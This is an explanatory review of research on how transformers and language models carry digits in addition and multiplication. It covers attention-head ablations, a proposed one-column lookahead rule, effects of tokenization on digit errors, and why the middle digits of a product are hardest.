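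Wang and colleagues then stopped the two most influential heads from attending to the deciding column. At d = 1, accuracy on sums with a carry fell from 99.2% to 34.8% in Mistral-7B, from 91.2% to 17.5% in Llama2-7B and from 99.3% to 1.5% in Gemma-7B. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Nearly all the resulting answers had the right column sum without the carry. The models thus use separate processes to add up a column and to retrieve its carry.

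At d = 4, the same intervention on the heads most influential at that length lowered the scores of Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B by only about six points each. It lowered Gemma-7B's score by 31 points, so its heads read something from a column four places away. It is less clear whether they read the carry, because Wang and colleagues give no ablation results for sums without a carry. The heads might only have been increasing Gemma-7B's general tendency to carry.

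Wang and colleagues tested whether the errors come from heads attending to the wrong column. They added 0.6 to the heads' attention weight on the deciding column (a head's weights over all tokens normally add up to 1). At d = 4, this raised accuracy on sums with a carry by 10 to 12 points in each model, but Mistral-7B still reached only 41.8%. At d = 10, the gains were between 1 and 6 points. The researchers conclude that misdirected attention is only part of the problem and that carry information also fades from what the heads copy.

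They also applied both interventions to random sums, 9,000 of each length. A separate program computed whether each digit should receive a carry and which column determined it. When there was no carry, the program blocked the heads from attending to the next column, and when there was one, it directed them to the column where the carry began. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 72.5% on ten-digit sums and from 3.0% to 38.2% on 20-digit sums, but reached only 0.2% on 60-digit sums.

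These gains show that many of Mistral-7B's errors came from carries, but not that the model could have found the carries itself, because the program solves the hard part of the problem for it. A short lookahead can't be the main cause of failure on 20-digit sums, since an otherwise flawless method with a one-column lookahead would get about 40% of random 20-digit sums right, compared with Mistral-7B's 3.0%. Wang and colleagues found that missed carries were the most common kind of error in short sums, while most errors in long sums came from misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns.

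### Training on long chains

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised task, removed most of the carry errors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a smaller model, on a million sums. Of these, 30% had a chain with a carry, 30% had a chain without one, and 40% were random sums of up to 80 digits. With training chains of up to length 10, the model correctly answered all test sums with a carry at d = 1 and d = 2, 99.7% of them at d = 4, and 91.7% at d = 10.

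The fine-tuned model kept its old method for short carry chains and gained two new kinds of attention head for longer ones. While the model processes the second operand, a detection head combines each digit of the first operand with the second operand's digit in the same column. Wang and colleagues think this lets the model work out the column's sum. A target head then attends directly to the column that determines the carry. Disabling the detection head disrupted the target head's attention, which suggests that the target head depends on it.

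| Heads disabled in fine-tuned Gemma2-2B | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 91.7 |
| Detection head | 100 | 100 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Target head | 100 | 100 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Both | 100 | 99.5 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Random heads | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 90.5 |

Without the new attention heads, the model gets about half of the longer chains right, as it would by guessing whether to carry. At d = 2, its accuracy is nearly as high without them. Llama2-7B developed similar heads and reached 97.3% accuracy at d = 10.

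Like the small two-layer networks, the fine-tuned models first compute the column sums and then use them to determine the carry. Pretrained transformers can evidently implement this procedure, so the original models' failure on long chains seems due more to their training than to their architecture.

Even with the new procedure, accuracy dropped sharply once chains were longer than those in training, both with and without a carry. In the model trained on chains of up to length 10, no attention head had a significant effect at length 12. This model's training included random sums with up to 80 digits, so it had seen long numbers but not chains of length 12.

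### The one-column lookahead rule

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) make a more specific claim than Wang and colleagues. They propose that, to predict a digit, a pretrained model computes the smallest and largest carry the next column could send, based on that column's raw sum. Under this rule, the model uses the carry if the two values are equal and otherwise picks one of them at random.

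In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, which produces a carry regardless of the units digits, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units digits, and the rule picks 3 or 4 at random with equal probability.

To test the rule, Baeumel and colleagues built five datasets of 100 three-digit sums that cover every way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. The table shows how often each model got that digit right. The figures for Gemma-2 come from the final version of their paper, and those for the older Gemma-7B come from their first preprint. The last column applies the score from the matched pairs to the two datasets in which the tens digits add up to 9.

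| Model | No carry, tens not 9 (231 + 124) | Carry from units stops at tens (236 + 125) | Tens create a carry (252 + 163) | Tens are 9, carry arrives (246 + 155) | Tens are 9, no carry (256 + 142) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 71 | 48 |
| Gemma-7B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 81 | 86 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 | 96 | 99 | 68 | 75 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 80 | 74 |
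| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Llama-3-8B is a special case because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. In the other four models, errors are concentrated where the rule predicts. Accuracy is at least 96% when the tens digits don't add up to 9, and between 68% and 94% when they do.

The rule is less accurate at predicting how often the models fail. Guessing would give 50% in both hard datasets and a score of about 0, but the scores run from 43 to 74, which chance can't explain with 100 sums in each dataset. These models must be getting some information about the carry from the units column, two places to the right of the digit they are writing, so their lookahead weakens after one column rather than stopping.

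Mistral-7B's score of 48 is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the same model barely distinguishes the cases at d = 2. Their sums at that length had five digits instead of three, and their prompts were different. Short sums may also be common enough in training text for the model to have learned many of them individually. Wang and colleagues patched one component at a time, so the small effect they found at d = 2 doesn't rule out carry information spread over several heads.

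Results on random sums are similar. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which occurs 10% of the time, so guessing at random whether there is a carry in those cases should give about 95%. With no worked example in the prompt, Mistral-7B reached 94.0% and Gemma-2-2B 92.2%. Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8%, above both estimates.

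When the models get the first digit wrong, they often adjust the rest of the answer. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with a 3 tends to write 391 rather than 301. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with a 4 tends to write 400 rather than 498. Both answers are closer to the correct total than they would be if only the first digit were wrong.

### Evidence from inside the models

Baeumel and colleagues arrived at their rule using probes, small classifiers that read a quantity out of a model's activations. They trained the probes to predict each digit of a three-digit answer when the model was about to write the hundreds digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the hundreds digit was easy to read and the tens digit less so. For the units digit, accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. They took this to mean that the models do not use the units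 digit at that point.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The carry depends on whether the units add up to 10 or more, which is hard to infer from the units digit of the answer. A 2, for example, could come from a column sum of 2 or 12. A model could therefore work out the carry without representing the digit, so a probe for the carry itself would have been a better test.

A later experiment on Gemma-2-9B provides stronger evidence that information about the next column matters. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on sums like 347 + 231 = 578. They replaced the activations of a group of neurons in the later layers, which earlier work had linked to the tens digit, with those from sums like 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens create a carry. This carry should change the hundreds digit from 5 to 6. Across 200 such cases, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that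 of the digit one higher rose by 48.8.

This is close to the effect that Wang and colleagues found at d = 1 in Mistral-7B, although they changed attention heads and Baeumel and colleagues changed MLP neurons. Both experiments show that the models use the next column to decide whether to carry. Neither rules out that columns further away also contribute, but more weakly, and the scores on three-digit sums suggest that they do.

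### Models that write three digits at a time

Llama-3-8B gets three-digit sums right even when a carry passes through the tens, and probes can read all three digits of its answer at once. It outputs the answer as a single token, so it must work out all three digits before it outputs any. A pretrained model can therefore resolve a carry chain of length 2 when its output format requires it, though three-digit sums may again be common enough to learn individually.

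Baeumel and colleagues looked for a limit between tokens using six-digit sums, which Llama-3 answers with two three-digit tokens. The last digit of the first token is the thousands digit. In 111721 + 111435, the carry into that digit comes directly from the hundreds. In 111382 + 111634, the hundreds add up to 9 and the carry comes from the tens. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when the carry came from the tens, as a one-column lookahead predicts.

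Baeumel and colleagues report the same behaviour in Llama-3-70B, a model almost nine times as large, but its results are harder to interpret. The model got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those with a direct carry and 48% of those with a carry from the tens. The last drop fits the rule. However, the model also made many errors without any carries, and its accuracy fell 12 points with a direct carry, which should be easy under the rule. The study also had no dataset in which the hundreds add up to 9 without a carry, so it can't show whether the model leaves out uncertain carries or is unable to detect them.

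### More numbers to add

The rule also offers a reason why adding several numbers is harder for models than adding two. With two numbers, the outgoing carry depends on the incoming carry only when the raw sum is 9. With four, a carry can be as large as 3, so this happens whenever the raw sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units.

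If the operands' digits are random, the last digit of a column's raw sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The next column is therefore uncertain 10% of the time with two numbers, 20% with three, 30% with four and 90% with ten. Tossing a coin in the uncertain cases would give the correct first digit 95%, 90%, 85% and 55% of the time overall. Baeumel and colleagues predict slightly higher accuracies of 97.4%, 92.8%, 87.8% and 55.5% because they again treat all column sums as equally likely.

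Measured accuracy falls as more numbers are added together. Mistral-7B got 93% of whole answers right with two three-digit numbers, 65% with three, 42% with four and less than 1% with seven. Baeumel and colleagues describe their prediction of first-digit accuracy as a very precise upper bound, but the models fall clearly short of it with eight or more numbers. The researchers suspect that training data contain few such sums.

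A method with a one-column lookahead can do better than the coin-tossing curve, so the curve isn't a true upper bound. With four numbers, the units add up to at least 10 about 93% of the time, so when the tens sum ends in 9, the method should almost always assume that the units push it over. Picking the likelier carry in every uncertain case would get the first digit right about 95% of the time instead of 85%. A model that only matches the coin-tossing curve falls well short of what one column of lookahead allows, so other errors must be contributing. Wen and colleagues fit their noise model to sums of several numbers, so the decline alone doesn't favour a missing step over noise as the explanation.

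### Newer models

Studies from 2026 partly support these findings, though they did not repeat the matched pairs. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors in much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, also cluster where the next column is a close carry. But they used random sums, in which long chains are rare.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on problems that included two-, four- and six-digit sums. Accuracy fell as numbers got longer, from 100% to about 70% in the final model, but it did not fall steadily with the length of the carry chain. The models did best on sums in which a carry crossed every column, with 96.8% to 100% right across the three stages. They did worst, with 65.6% to 73.8% right, on "carry distractors", which contain digit patterns that suggest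 a carry but have no long chain.

The long chains in this test may have been unusually familiar to the model, which could explain why the result seems to contradict the earlier ones. The 128 sums at each length include only 98 different ones, and one of the four-digit sums, 9999 + 1 = 10000, also appears in Olmo's training data. Dalton notes that the constructed long-chain sums were less varied than the others. The results also combine direct answers with step-by-step answers, in which the model can write down a carry before using it.

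A strong tendency to carry would also produce high accuracy on long carries and low accuracy on distractors, the pattern seen in Gemma-7B at d = 4. The two groups of sums aren't matched, so the test can't determine whether this tendency explains the result. A test on a newer model would need chains built from varied digits, a counterpart without the carry for each chain, and direct answers only.

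Dalton also tried to change carries inside the model. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations with probes, but patching activations between sums with opposite carries never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. This test was stricter than those of Wang and colleagues and Baeumel and colleagues, who measured the probability of a single digit, because the whole answer had to change exactly as the new carry required. Dalton also patched the activations while the model was working step by step, so it may have been able to recover the original carry from what it had already written.

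## Which digits of a sum go wrong

Wang et al. and Baeumel et al. mostly tested the leading digits of a sum, where a carry can come from furthest away. But carries alone do not make the leading digits much harder than the others, or the middle digits any harder.

### The curve that carries predict

In a random sum of two numbers, the chance of an incoming carry rises from 0 in the units column to almost 50% in the hundreds column.

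Errors should level off almost as quickly. Suppose a method checks only the column to the right of each digit, and assumes no carry if that column alone doesn't determine it. The method fails when that column's digits sum to 9 (a 10% chance) and the column receives a carry. The error rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% for the hundreds digit, 0.1 × 0.495 = 4.95% for the thousands digit and about 5% for every digit further left. Each extra column the method checks moves the start of the plateau one column left.

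Noisy execution gives a similar curve. Suppose a network computes the carry potential from all the columns, but with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05. Beyond the first few columns, the potential has nearly the same distribution in every column, so the chance that it falls close enough to 1 for the noise to cause a mistake hardly changes.

| Columns to the right of the digit | 0 (units) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
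|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incoming carry, % | 0 | 45 | 49.5 | 49.95 | 50 |
| Errors with a lookahead of one, % | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 |
| Errors with a lookahead of two, % | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Errors with noise of 0.05, % | 0 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The noisy network does slightly worse on the tens digit because the potential there changes in steps of 0.1 and, in 9% of sums, equals exactly 1.

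None of these curves falls again towards the leading end. About 10% of leading columns also propagate carries, so an extra digit at the front of the answer goes wrong about as often as an interior digit. If the noise grew with the number of columns, errors would keep rising to the left instead of peaking in the middle. A strong peak in the middle of a sum therefore needs another cause.

### Where models make their errors

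The evidence on position is incomplete, and only some of it matches this curve. Wen and colleagues found that interior columns behave alike in sums of three ten-digit numbers, while the two end columns differ. Bie and colleagues report that several frontier models are more accurate on the lowest-order digits. Both results fit an error rate that plateaus and then drops at the units end. Jelassi and colleagues' results on 20-digit sums do not, because the errors were concentrated in the two leading positions.

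The three-digit sums of Baeumel and colleagues can't separate a difficulty with longer carry chains from a difficulty with the leading position, because the hundreds digit is the only one that can have a chain longer than 1.

Errors can even follow the opposite pattern. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer network to add four numbers between 0 and 999 and tracked its error on each answer digit. The network learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last. If training had stopped partway, most errors would have been at the units end, where errors from carrying would not occur.

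Part of the explanation is that the thousands digit is easy to guess. It is a 1 in about 46% of these sums and a 2 in another 46%, whereas all ten values of the units digit are equally likely. A large leading digit in one operand also makes a large total more likely, but one operand's units digit gives no information about the answer's units digit, because the other three operands can shift it to any value.

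Zhao and colleagues propose that the network uses carries to learn the lower digits, because a column's digit is easier to learn once the network can predict the carry out of that column. When adding two numbers, for example, a column that contains an 8 and produces no carry must have 8 or 9 as its answer digit. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, and the network never learned the lower digits. It also failed when they kept the correct answers but didn't train it on the thousands digit, so random labels alone don't explain the failure.

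This order isn't universal. Quirke and Barez's network, which added two numbers, learned the units digit fastest. Where errors occur can therefore depend on how many numbers a network adds and how long it has trained, as well as on carries.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied sums that Llama-3-8B answers with a single token, so the order in which digits are written can't affect the errors. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the units digit.

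Levy and Geva take this as evidence that the model handles each digit separately, as if it had misread one of them. Some of these errors could equally be carry errors. In one of their examples, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they consider 823 and 633 likely wrong answers. The units add up to 23, so a model that carried 1 instead of 2 would write 823. But 633 can't come from a missed carry, because its hundreds digit is two too small and that column receives a carry of only 1.

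### Three-digit tokens and the fourth digit

The most extreme position effect in addition comes from an older model and has little to do with carries. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 eight worked examples, then tested it on sums of two seven- to nine-digit numbers. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas to the number forces grouping from the right, which gives 8, 302 and 080.

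Accuracy was 75.6% with digits grouped left to right and 97.8% with digits grouped right to left. Dollar signs or hash signs worked about as well as commas as separators, so the model's familiarity with commas doesn't explain the improvement. The additional tokens don't explain it either, because separators that kept the left-to-right grouping didn't help.

Singh and Strouse then generated 1,300 sums with controlled lengths. With left-to-right grouping, the model got about 94% of sums right when the answer was as long as one of the operands, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. Of the 400 sums with longer answers, the model answered 33 correctly. In 365 it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and the other two answers were invalid or had the wrong length.

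Their example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, suggests why the fourth digit is vulnerable:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| Second number | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Answer | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The first tokens of the two numbers add up to 1182, but the first answer token holds only three digits. The final 2, which a carry raises to 3, therefore becomes the first digit of the next token. The other two digits of that token come from the second tokens of the operands. When the operands are equally long and the answer has no extra digit, the answer tokens line up with the operand tokens.

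The model seems to have guessed this left-over digit. Even when it was right, it spread its probability almost as widely as a random choice among ten tokens would. Its accuracy of 8.25% is also close to the 10% that guessing would give. Its wrong guesses were only slightly more likely to be off by one than by a larger amount.

But misaligned tokens don't fully explain the failure. The seventh digit is left over in the same way, yet the model got it wrong only some of the time. The model also handled sums of a nine-digit and a seven-digit number, even though the shorter number's tokens don't line up with the answer's.

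This one failure explains almost all of the gap between the two groupings. If every pair of lengths is equally common, about 23% of random sums have an answer longer than both operands. With 8.25% accuracy on those sums and 94% on the rest, overall accuracy would be about 74%, close to the measured 75.6%.

The model could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples led it to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Adding commas only to the answer helped much less. Commas in the problem made less difference to GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scored 84.4% without them and 98.9% with them. The gap was smaller still in the June 2023 version but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo.

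Newer models still group digits in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models tokenize each digit separately, while OpenAI's latest open models and newer Llama models have tokens for up to three digits. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's work as the reason its model groups digits in threes from the right.

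GPT-5 still groups digits from the left, and Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the operands' length was a multiple of three. They suggest that the extra errors at other lengths come from the one- or two-digit token at the end of each number. This is probably a different effect from failure on sums that have one more digit than the operands. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers have that extra digit, whatever the length, so failure on them would not recur every three digits.

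### What a carry count can hide

Singh and Strouse also plotted accuracy against the number of carries, found no trend, and concluded that carries had little effect on performance. That is clearly right for the fourth-digit failure, but the remaining errors look very much like carry errors.

With right-to-left grouping, the model got 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of these, a digit was off by one, always the last digit in its token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. With left-to-right grouping and no extra digit, 51 of 56 errors were of this kind. In all the off-by-one errors, the correct token was the model's second choice.

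Counting all carries could obscure this pattern because most carries stay inside tokens, where the model made almost no such errors. In a nine-digit sum, a carry can leave any of the nine columns, but it crosses a token boundary from only two of them.

The carry count also groups easy sums with hard ones, since a sum without carries can need as much lookahead as one with four. Suppose a model looks only one column ahead and guesses the carry at random whenever that column is propagating. In a random eight-digit sum, the seven columns left of the units include about 0.6 propagating columns on average when the sum has three to five carries, and about 0.75 when it has two or six. The model's error rate plotted against the number of carries would therefore form a shallow U with no overall slope, even though every error came from a carry chain.

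A model that always left out uncertain carries would make more errors on sums with more carries, because it would have more chances to miss one. The flat result is therefore evidence against that default, but not against an effect of chain length.

The number of boundary errors roughly indicates how many digits past each token boundary the model used. The 1,300 sums have 2,600 token boundaries, so 24 errors is a rate of about 0.9%. Using only one digit past each boundary would cause about 130 errors, using two would cause about a dozen, and using the whole next token would cause fewer than one. The model made fewer errors than one digit would cause but more than the whole token would, so it may have used the next token imprecisely. Checking this would require knowing whether the digits after each error added up to nearly 1000.

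### Other causes that resemble carries

Token boundaries can produce a peak in errors in the middle of a sum. With right-to-left, three-digit grouping, an eight-digit answer has boundaries after the millions and thousands digits, which are second and fifth from the left, so errors at the thousands boundary would look like a weakness in the middle digits. Counting positions from both ends helps to separate token effects from carry effects, because carry effects depend on the distance from the units digit, whereas left-to-right token boundaries depend on the distance from the first digit. *IGC* (2025) notes that in Llama 3.1, which groups from the left, the token that holds a given place value depends on the length of the number. The thousands digit comes first in its token in a seven-digit number, second in an eight-digit number and last in a nine-digit number.

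Misalignment can also make errors peak in the middle digits. If a model has a 1% chance of losing its place at each digit and writes random digits from then on, about 4% of its fifth digits and 16% of its twentieth digits will be wrong. Errors then increase towards the units, but they fall again if the model finds its place near the end of the numbers. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the higher accuracy that Bie and colleagues found on the lowest-order digits.

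The size of a misalignment may also depend on tokenization. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misalign two numbers, they most often shift one by three columns, the length of one token. Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, usually shift by one column. A random wrong digit differs from the correct digit by 1 about a fifth of the time, so off-by-one digits alone don't prove a carry problem.

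The effect of operand length can be mistaken for an effect of digit position. The fifteenth digit from the right exists only in long sums, which models get wrong more often for many reasons. An error curve that pools short and long sums will therefore make that digit look hard even if its position doesn't matter.

### What a position study has to hold fixed

To isolate the effect of position, a study has to control at least four things.

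- **Chain length.** The digits under comparison need the same chain length, and equally many of their chains should deliver a carry. One could take a block of columns with raw sums of 9, 9 and 12, move it along a twelve-digit sum and keep every other raw sum between 2 and 7. A second set with 7 in place of 12 would supply the chains without a carry.
- **Operand and answer length.** *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) varies chain length while keeping both lengths fixed, in models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. The format matters too. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses networks trained on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056 and tests them on sums like 049+007=0056. The numbers are still below 100, so a new failure there would come from the layout rather than from harder carries.
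- **Tokenization.** A model with single-digit tokens avoids the problem. Otherwise, each digit needs to have the same place within its token. With an open model, researchers can change the grouping directly instead of adding commas, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) does for ten-digit sums in Llama 3.1.
- **Earlier digits.** A wrong digit can spoil the ones after it. Researchers can supply the correct earlier digits, as *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* does for one of its measures, or stop at the first error, as Wen and colleagues do.

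An analysis that counts only the first error in each sum must also divide the number of first errors at each position by the number of sums with no earlier error. If every digit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the first error falls on the first digit in 5% of sums but on the tenth in only 3.2%, because many sums already contain an error by then.

Correct earlier digits also make some later digits easier to predict. In 35556 + 24447 = 60003, the initial 6 implies that the next column produced a carry. That column's digits add up to 9, so it must also have received a carry, and its answer digit must be 0. The same reasoning gives the next two digits, so only the first digit requires working through a long carry chain. Models may well use such clues, since those that wrongly began 246 + 155 with a 3 tended to continue with a 9, as if the tens column had produced no carry. A study that supplies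 the correct earlier digits should therefore compare positions only at the digit just left of each chain.

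## Why the middle digits of a product are hardest

Unlike in a sum, the middle digits of a product are the hardest, because computing each one requires adding several digit products to the incoming carry.

### The columns of a four-digit product

Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes 16 digit products, because each digit of one number multiplies each digit of the other. If the units column is column 0, the product of digits from columns i and j belongs in column i + j. Columns 0 to 6 therefore hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 digit products, and column 7 holds only a carry. The table works through 3847 × 6295 = 24,216,865. A column's raw sum is now the sum of its digit products, before the incoming carry.

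| Column | Digit products | Raw sum | Incoming carry | Total | Answer digit | Largest possible outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7×5 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7×9, 4×5 | 83 | 3 | 86 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 7×2, 4×9, 8×5 | 90 | 8 | 98 | 8 | 26 |
| 3 | 7×6, 4×2, 8×9, 3×5 | 137 | 9 | 146 | 6 | 35 |
| 4 | 4×6, 8×2, 3×9 | 67 | 14 | 81 | 1 | 27 |
| 5 | 8×6, 3×2 | 54 | 8 | 62 | 2 | 18 |
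| 6 | 3×6 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding two numbers never produces a carry larger than 1. In long multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the first four columns from the right can produce carries of up to 8, 17, 26 and 35, and 9999 × 9999 reaches all four limits.

When carries are this large, columns can no longer be sorted into those that stop a carry, create one or pass one on. From column 2 upwards, the incoming carry can be 10 or more, so a column's raw sum alone never determines its outgoing carry, and chain length is no longer a useful measure. The carry potential still gives the correct carry. For column 4, it is 13.7 + 0.90 + 0.083 + 0.0035 = 14.6865, and the carry is the whole-number part, 14.

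The units digit of a product depends only on the units digits of the operands. If two four-digit numbers end in 7 and 5, their product ends in 5, because 7 × 5 = 35. The leading digits of the operands give an estimate of the product. Any number from 3800 to 3899 times any number from 6200 to 6299 lies between 23.56 and 24.56 million, so the first digit is 2 and the second is 3 or 4, but the third could be any digit.

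Neither shortcut works for the middle digits. All eight operand digits enter column 3 directly, and an estimate precise enough to determine that digit would need nearly all of them too. Leaving out part of the calculation also reduces accuracy far more than it does in addition, where a method with a lookahead of one column gets about 95% of digits right. Suppose a network has the correct carry into column 3 but leaves out one of the four digit products. The best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true of 27% of random digit pairs. With two products missing, the best guess is right 14.5% of the time, and with three missing, 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from picking a digit at random.

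### A U-shaped accuracy curve

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on products of three- to five-digit numbers and measured accuracy at each digit of the answer. Accuracy was above 95% at both ends and fell to about 10% in the middle, the same as guessing. Both models had this U-shaped curve with training sets of 6,480 to 64,800 examples, and the dip was deeper for longer numbers.

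They attribute the difficulty of the middle digits to models learning the simplest usable shortcut for each digit. To measure a shortcut's quality, they keep a few operand digits, replace the others with zeros, multiply, and count how often a given digit of the product is correct. Keeping the units digit of each operand always gives the correct units digit. Keeping a few digits often, but not always, gives the correct leading digit. In their example of 93 × 47, keeping only the leading digits gives 90 × 40 = 3600, but the true product is 4371, so the leading digit is off by one. For the middle digits, accuracy stays low until the shortcut includes most of the operands' digits.

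This fits the curve well, but it gives less support to their broader conclusion that models don't learn a multiplication algorithm at all. To test that conclusion, they also trained models on partial products, such as one digit of the first number times the whole second number, which made them slightly worse at full two-digit multiplication. This result is hard to interpret because a model that used partial products internally could also get worse at one task after training on another.

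The high accuracy on last digits, at the right-hand end of the U, seems to depend on fine-tuning. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) found that language models often predicted the first digit of a product correctly but missed the last one, even though the last digit depends only on the product of the two units digits. For five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13. Supplying all the correct earlier digits raised this to 0.43, and raised Mistral-7B's average from 0.22 to 0.55. The earlier digits add no information about the last digit beyond what the units digits provide, so these models apparently weren't using the simple rule reliably.

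### Sensitivity to the operands

A more general explanation uses sensitivity, the number of input digits that would each change a given output digit if altered alone, averaged over all inputs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated it for binary numbers in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. In a product of two N-digit binary numbers, sensitivity rises from the ends to a peak of about N in the middle. In a sum, it grows much more slowly with length.

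Sensitivity peaks in the middle because the middle columns sum the most digit products. When two N-digit binary numbers are multiplied, a middle column has about N pairs of digits. Changing one digit of a pair changes their product only if the other digit is 1, which happens half the time. The column has about 2N digits, so its sensitivity is about N, even before counting carries.

A rough calculation for random decimal digits gives a similar contrast. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the column 3 digit has a sensitivity of about 7.0 out of a possible 8, compared with 1.6 for the units digit. A digit well inside a sum has a sensitivity of about 2.8, however long the numbers are, because changing a digit further to the right rarely affects it.

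Amiri and colleagues use an earlier result by Hahn and Rofin to link sensitivity to training. A transformer can represent a function that depends on every input digit only if its weights are so finely balanced that small changes ruin its answers. Training rarely finds such weights for long inputs.

Small transformers trained to multiply 12-digit binary numbers were substantially less accurate at the sensitive middle digits, even where the digits at both ends were all correct. Accuracy also dropped in the middle when a network predicted all the digits at once instead of writing them from left to right, so the drop doesn't come from the order of writing or from errors in earlier digits causing errors in later ones.

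They also proved that the number of intermediate steps a transformer must write to find the middle digit grows at least in proportion to N. The proof covers the worst case and an idealized transformer in which each attention head reads only one position. It concerns how the difficulty grows with length, so it doesn't rule out learning the middle digits of short products.

### Middle digits that training never reaches

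In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units first. The network learned columns 0, 1 and 7 of the product quickly and column 2 later, but never learned columns 3 to 6. Fewer than 1% of its answers were entirely correct, and a 12-layer network did no better.

The smaller network got about 81% of its digits right, which is roughly one and a half wrong digits per answer. Guessing four columns at random would give 3.6 wrong digits, so the network had learned something about the middle columns. But when Bai and colleagues changed one operand digit at a time, the middle answer digits did not respond to all the operand digits they depend on. The network was leaving out inputs it needed, and no amount of extra precision would correct that.

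The odds of getting a digit right when some digit products are missing suggest why training stalls on the middle digits. A network that adds a second or third product to its calculation of column 3 gains only a few percentage points of accuracy, and most of the gain comes when it adds the last one. Training works by small improvements, so it gets little signal from the earlier products.

Bai and colleagues overcame this by also training two attention heads to predict the column's total at each answer digit, as in the table above. The total is a useful target because its last digit is the answer digit and the rest is the outgoing carry. With this extra training, a two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. The original network therefore had enough layers and failed because it didn't learn the method from ordinary training.

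Another two-layer network reached 100% accuracy after training on written-out steps that the researchers gradually removed. Its first-layer heads mostly read one pair of digits at a time and stored the result at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer then collected the results needed for each output digit. For column 2, for example, it gathered the three products in that column and the products from columns 0 and 1 that determine the carry.

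### Spaces between the digits

Putting a space between digits is a much simpler change that also works. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes six-layer networks trained on a million examples to write four-digit products from left to right. The best network trained with spaces reached 89% accuracy, and two others that differed only in their random starting point reached 80% and 78%. A network trained without spaces reached 1%.

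With spaces, the networks learned the outermost columns, 0 and 7, first, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Without spaces, the middle columns never improved enough. The researchers suggest that a space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit, while without spaces the same position must also represent the digit just written. They did not test this against other explanations, such as a benefit from the extra computation, and they trained only one network without spaces.

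Spaces between digits can't be enough, because Deng and colleagues also used them and their models still scored about 10% on the middle digits. They used at most 64,800 examples and fine-tuned existing language models rather than training new ones, so either difference could matter.

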